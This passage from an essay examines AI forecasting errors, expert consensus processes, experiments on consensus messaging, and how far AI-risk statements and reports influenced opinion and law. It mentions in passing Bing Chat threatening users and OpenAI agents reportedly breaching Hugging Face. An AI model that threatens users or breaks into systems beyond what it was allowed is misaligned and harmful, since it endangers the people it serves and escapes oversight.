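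The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem as important as the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, but it reached 94% by September.

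Some people did expect faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. They had helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own work, as Todd partly was.

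Todd's misses are also less independent than they look. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent speed-up would last, and that his forecasts often split the difference. Anyone who did the same would have been too low on mathematics, programming and the length of tasks that AI can complete. Many experts missed many forecasts largely for this one reason, so their errors were correlated.

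Experts who underestimated AI's capabilities did not necessarily underestimate its dangers, because an estimate of risk also depends on how likely a capable system is to cause harm. Suppose two experts each saw a 20% chance of AI becoming capable of escaping human control by 2040. One thought such a system would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thought 50%, so their overall estimates were 0.4% and 10%. If both now raise the 20% to 80%, their overall estimates become 1.6% and 40%. Both should be more worried than before, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 25, and no mathematics benchmark can show which of them is right about the chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe.

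Todd's results are a reason not to infer AI's consequences too quickly from its capabilities. He and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he finds that they were right. So people can badly misjudge what AI will be able to do and still be right, at least for a while, about its effects on the world.

In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. The forecasting record makes that view look much harder to defend after 2026. It does less to weaken the position of people who are unworried because they expect monitoring to work or AI systems to behave well.

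### Agreeing too soon

Some philosophers think that seeking consensus on a young subject is a mistake. Stegenga describes a dilemma from the philosopher Miriam Solomon: experts who meet before the evidence is good enough can't honestly agree, but if they wait until researchers in the field have agreed, they only announce the result. For example, when a 1994 conference on bacteria and ulcers took place, researchers had already accepted the link. The useful period in between is short, and research on loss of control over AI doesn't seem to have reached it.

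Early agreement can also silence people who turn out to be right. In 1984, the physician Barry Marshall challenged the view that acid causes ulcers by infecting himself with the bacteria that do cause them, then curing himself with antibiotics. He later shared a Nobel Prize for this work. If AI experts settled now on one account of how AI could become dangerous, researchers with another account might struggle to get funding or attention.

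Stegenga replies that a consensus loses dissent only if people reach it by ignoring some of the evidence or its complexity. A panel can narrow its range of opinion and still report objections. The IPCC works somewhat like this, according to Bommasani, because its authors may set out alternative interpretations where they can't agree.

This is a good answer for evidence that already exists, but dissenters also produce new evidence. No panel could have considered the result of Marshall's experiment on himself before he did it. A panel should therefore say which experiments might prove the minority right, and funders should pay for some of them. The panel could also ask members for private estimates before they meet and publish these with the final text, so that readers can see how much of the agreement came from the discussion.

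Two panels with different members, staff and chairs would be more informative about whether an answer is right than one panel twice the size. Bommasani warns, however, that running several consensus processes at once could fragment the field, because the aim is a single collective view. That is a reasonable concern for a minister who needs one answer.

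## Have these documents changed opinion, research or law?

Ministers may ignore even a clear answer from experts, and those who act on it may have been planning to act anyway. It is particularly hard to isolate the effects of the 2023 letters because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a few months earlier, and the public, governments and investors were all paying much more attention to AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers ChatGPT as a simpler explanation for effects that critics blame on talk of extinction. The product attracted interest and money, and faster development then made more people worry. ChatGPT could also explain effects that organisers attribute to their letters.

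Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who sees a message. They have run good experiments on public opinion, though mostly about climate change. For laws and companies, the only evidence is the order of events and what the people involved said about their reasons.

### Telling people that scientists agree

Many campaigners hope that people who learn how much scientists agree will come to share the scientists' view and then support action. Psychologists call this the gateway belief model. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) tested it in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, an experiment with 1,104 Americans. Most participants saw some version of the message that 97% of climate scientists think people are causing climate change, and they raised their estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points more than a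 control group did.

The effect shrank at each later step. On scales from 0 to 100, each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that people cause it and, counting indirect routes, about 0.10 points more worry. Each point on those three scales went with 0.08, 0.08 and 0.19 points more support for action. The effect of the message on support was therefore about

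$$12.8 \times (0.12 \times 0.08 + 0.15 \times 0.08 + 0.10 \times 0.19) \approx 0.5$$

points out of 100.

Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, objected that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message had directly changed key beliefs and indirectly changed support. Kahan's comparison is the safer test of cause because the study randomly assigned who saw the message. The people whose estimates of the scientific consensus rose most were not a random group, and they may have been readier to change their other answers too.

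*The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) settled part of the argument with a larger experiment. Half of its 6,301 American participants saw the 97% message, and the other half did a word-sorting task. Questions about drink-driving, the Apple Watch and Star Wars hid the study's purpose. This time the two groups differed on every outcome, including support for action, which rose by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale with the message and 0.03 without it.

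Worry about global warming rose by 0.28 points among people who saw the message, but it also rose by 0.18 points in the control group, which had only sorted words. Without the control group, the message's effect would have looked almost three times as large as it was.

Većkalov and colleagues (2024) then tested the message abroad with 10,527 participants in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. The table gives the results of both experiments as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of their answers. The 2019 study instead divided by the spread of the changes in people's answers, which is narrower and makes the effects look larger. The middle column shows the 2019 effects recalculated with the spread of the answers themselves, which is closer to the 2024 study's method.

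| Outcome | US, 2019, as published | US, 2019, recalculated | 27 countries, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that people cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.47 means that the average person who saw the message gave a higher estimate of agreement than about 68% of the control group. The equivalent figure for support for action is 51%, where 50% would mean no effect. Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence against any direct effect on support.

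The participants were mostly educated city-dwellers who already put scientific agreement at 85% on average, so the message had little room to raise their estimates. It raised them more among people on the political right and those who trusted climate scientists less, mainly because their estimates had started lower. This should reassure campaigners who fear that such messages only polarise people. But a single message had very little effect on support for climate policy.

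### Would this work for AI risk?

As of 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested how people respond when told how far experts agree about AI risk. The closest study, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), is about AI's benefits. In its two experiments, messages about scientific consensus made people more hopeful about AI, and such changes in turn made them more supportive of AI research. People may react differently to a consensus about risks.

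There is also much less agreement to report on AI risk than on climate change. An honest message based on the AI Impacts surveys would have to describe researchers as divided. When Većkalov and colleagues added to their message that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, the addition had no further effect. They suspect that 88% may be too low to convince people.

Americans also trust AI scientists less than climate experts, mainly because many worry that AI research is having dangerous unintended consequences, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. People with that worry might be quite willing to believe a warning about AI, so low trust in the scientists doesn't necessarily make their warnings less persuasive.

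Campaigners may not need to persuade many more people that AI risk matters. In a 2023 national poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% agreed that it should be a global priority. But people can agree with that and still care more about other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

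Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots. When the team tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

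The authors work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they were looking for themes that would help. Searches are also a crude measure of success for the extinction statement, because its organisers wanted experts to learn that other experts were worried, which could happen without anyone searching. Still, if the statement had caused a lasting surge of public interest, it would probably be visible in these data.

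Some members of the public rejected the CAIS statement because it compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, one respondent objected that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities points out that such people might still support action to reduce the risk.

Arguments can have large effects on a willing audience. At the Harvard event on existential risk, the median risk estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the few self-described experts, the only changes were decreases. But the audience had chosen to attend and there was no control group, so we can't tell how much the answers would have changed anyway.

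A warning may also persuade people less than an event does. The research firm Engagious tested scripts on focus groups of American liberals and conservatives for *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI agents breaching Hugging Face, and catastrophic risk seemed plausible to people who had dismissed it. This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and the script changed in other ways too.

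In the July groups, people supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. If that is true more widely, the gateway model may be a poor guide to AI policy, since people can support safety rules without first accepting what experts say about extinction.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics, including those who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group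 read nothing.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The results for immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, were mixed:

- In the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also *rose*, by 0.18 points out of five.
- In the second, ratings of how much such harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (adjusted *p* = 0.051).
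- The third and largest study found no significant effect on that rating, with an estimated rise of 0.11.

Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. People in every group, including those who had read about the end of humanity, thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

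The second study's result and the way the experiments measured concern are both reasons not to treat the matter as closed. A person can rate two dangers nine out of ten without choosing between them, but parliaments and funders have to divide limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas and funding. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

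Warnings about extinction may have influenced the 2026 International Report, which dropped its sections on bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on emerging risks, but Bengio gave other reasons for the change.

### From a speech to a law

According to *Big bang, low bar*, existential risk from AI had come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament by the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the Parliament in September that year.

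This shows that the statement reached her and that she found it useful, but not that it changed what she did. The EU passed its AI Act six months later, but the Commission had proposed the law in 2021, two years before the statement. Politicians often quote documents to support something they have already decided to do.

The statement's effect on the summit is just as uncertain. The summit took place about five months after the statement, and the signatures may have helped persuade governments to attend. But ChatGPT could have prompted both, in which case the summit might have happened without the statement.

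Governments agreed at Bletchley to produce the International Report because they were already worried about frontier AI. If one of them later adopts a policy that fits the report's findings, that worry may have led to both the policy and the report.

The report's influence is easiest to trace in other expert documents. The Singapore Consensus used it as a basis for its draft, and the UN Panel cites it. A citation in a law or official strategy would be stronger evidence that the report influenced a decision, but even then it might have had no effect. Governments can also take part in an assessment without accepting its findings, as the US did before it declined to back the 2026 edition. A presentation to diplomats, like the UN Panel's in Geneva, doesn't commit their governments to a policy.

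California is a more promising case. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". A working group of academics then prepared *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for him (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Newsom later signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

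The same governor rejected one bill, received expert advice and then signed another, so the advice quite plausibly mattered. But similarities between the report and the law don't show that it did, because legislators could have found the same ideas in several places. Four months before the report came out, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had already recommended incident reporting, whistleblower protections and published plans for reducing risk. Even when a law's preamble praises an expert report, this shows only that legislators wanted to be associated with the report, not which clauses they would have left out without it.

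Newsom could also have guessed roughly what the experts would recommend, because five of the report's 23 authors had co-written a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy, the principle he had invoked in his veto. Advisers who shared his approach could still improve a bill, but they were less likely to change his mind.

| Possible effect | What happened | How strong is the link? |
|---|---|---|
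| Extinction statement on political speeches | Von der Leyen quoted it | Strong for the speech, weak for any later law |
| Extinction statement on the Bletchley summit | The summit followed about five months later | Weak: ChatGPT could explain both |
| California report on SB 53 | The governor it was written for signed the law | Moderate: other people had recommended similar measures |
| International Report on government policy | Governments commissioned it, and other expert bodies cite it | Strong for later expert documents, weak for policy |

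Better evidence would be a draft bill that changed after legislators read a report, or a record from the time in which an official described what the government would have done without the report.

### How much evidence should a law need?

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 authors led by Rishi Bommasani, argues that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting a "highly committal" policy to address it. Bommasani and colleagues made the case for evidence-based policy again in *Science* in 2025. In his paper on NeurIPS, Bommasani acknowledges that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly. He favors pursuing them aggressively, because governments may otherwise make important policy without consulting scientists.

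Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who takes a harder line. He wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems.

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but think that demanding too much of it before acting can make it harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others give no warning, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful flights.

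They also point out that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". People can honestly ask for more evidence before Congress acts on AI, but legislators can't easily tell whether the request is honest.

Casper and colleagues' solution is to distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. *Process* regulation limits how they do it, for example by making them register a model or document its risks. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to introduce reporting requirements, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. In their comparison from February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine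 of them, and the UK and the US had adopted one each.

The standard of evidence for a rule should depend on how much the rule costs. Suppose a reporting rule costs companies $10 million a year and has a 5% chance each year of exposing a flaw in time to prevent $1 billion of damage. Its expected benefit is $50 million a year, so it is worth having, even though in most years it will prevent nothing. A ban with the same chance of preventing the same damage would not be worth having if it cost $1 billion a year, which is 20 times its expected benefit. A legislator who applied the same standard to both measures, whether by demanding proof of harm or by regulating every plausible danger, would get one of them wrong.

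On this view, the two sides are closer than they seem. Bommasani and his co-authors reserved their high standard for highly committal policies, and a duty to fill in a form is hardly one. The two sides disagree more over measures in between. An independent risk assessment counts as process regulation, but it can work like a ban if a company has to pass it before releasing a model. Casper and colleagues answer worries about overreach by saying that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is fair, but it assumes policymakers will read the information sensibly, and the press coverage of AI surveys suggests they might not.

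Casper and colleagues also say that the 2024 article hid conflicts of interest. Five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research and several founders of AI start-ups, had undisclosed ties to companies. Readers should have been told about these ties, although they don't make the argument wrong. Personal relations seem to have survived the dispute, since Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions. Bommasani and Casper also both helped write the interim International Report, so two people can know the same evidence well and still disagree about when a government should act on it.

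### What companies and researchers did

The pause letter didn't lead to a pause. Companies went on to train systems more powerful than GPT-4, including OpenAI's GPT-5. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, within months.

Even if the labs had started no record-breaking training runs for six months, it would have been hard to tell whether the letter was the reason, because they don't start such runs every month. Testing whether the letter changed what people discussed is even harder. It came out a few weeks after the Bing Chat incidents, during the excitement over ChatGPT, and journalists and politicians would surely have discussed AI risk that spring without it. The letter may have given them a convenient event to discuss, which is roughly what many of its signatories had hoped for.

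The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, and their companies continued building AI. The companies have also publicly committed to risk assessments and staged releases. The statement may have made such commitments easier to ask for, but the companies also had to consider regulators, customers, lawsuits and their own staff. Comparing them with companies whose leaders didn't sign would not show whether the statement influenced these commitments, because leaders who were already worried were more likely to sign.

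The 2015 letter and its grants still have the best-documented effect on researchers, because Open Philanthropy's reviewers asked which of the projects would have happened anyway. Few organisers have asked that question about their own documents.

Researchers could also run experiments. When the next edition of the International Report comes out, its team could brief a random half of interested legislators' offices immediately and the other half three months later. Researchers could compare the two groups' questions, speeches and amendments during those three months. Staff in the two groups would talk to one another, which would blur the comparison, and no single briefing is likely to change a law, but such a trial would be better evidence of influence than a quotation in a speech.
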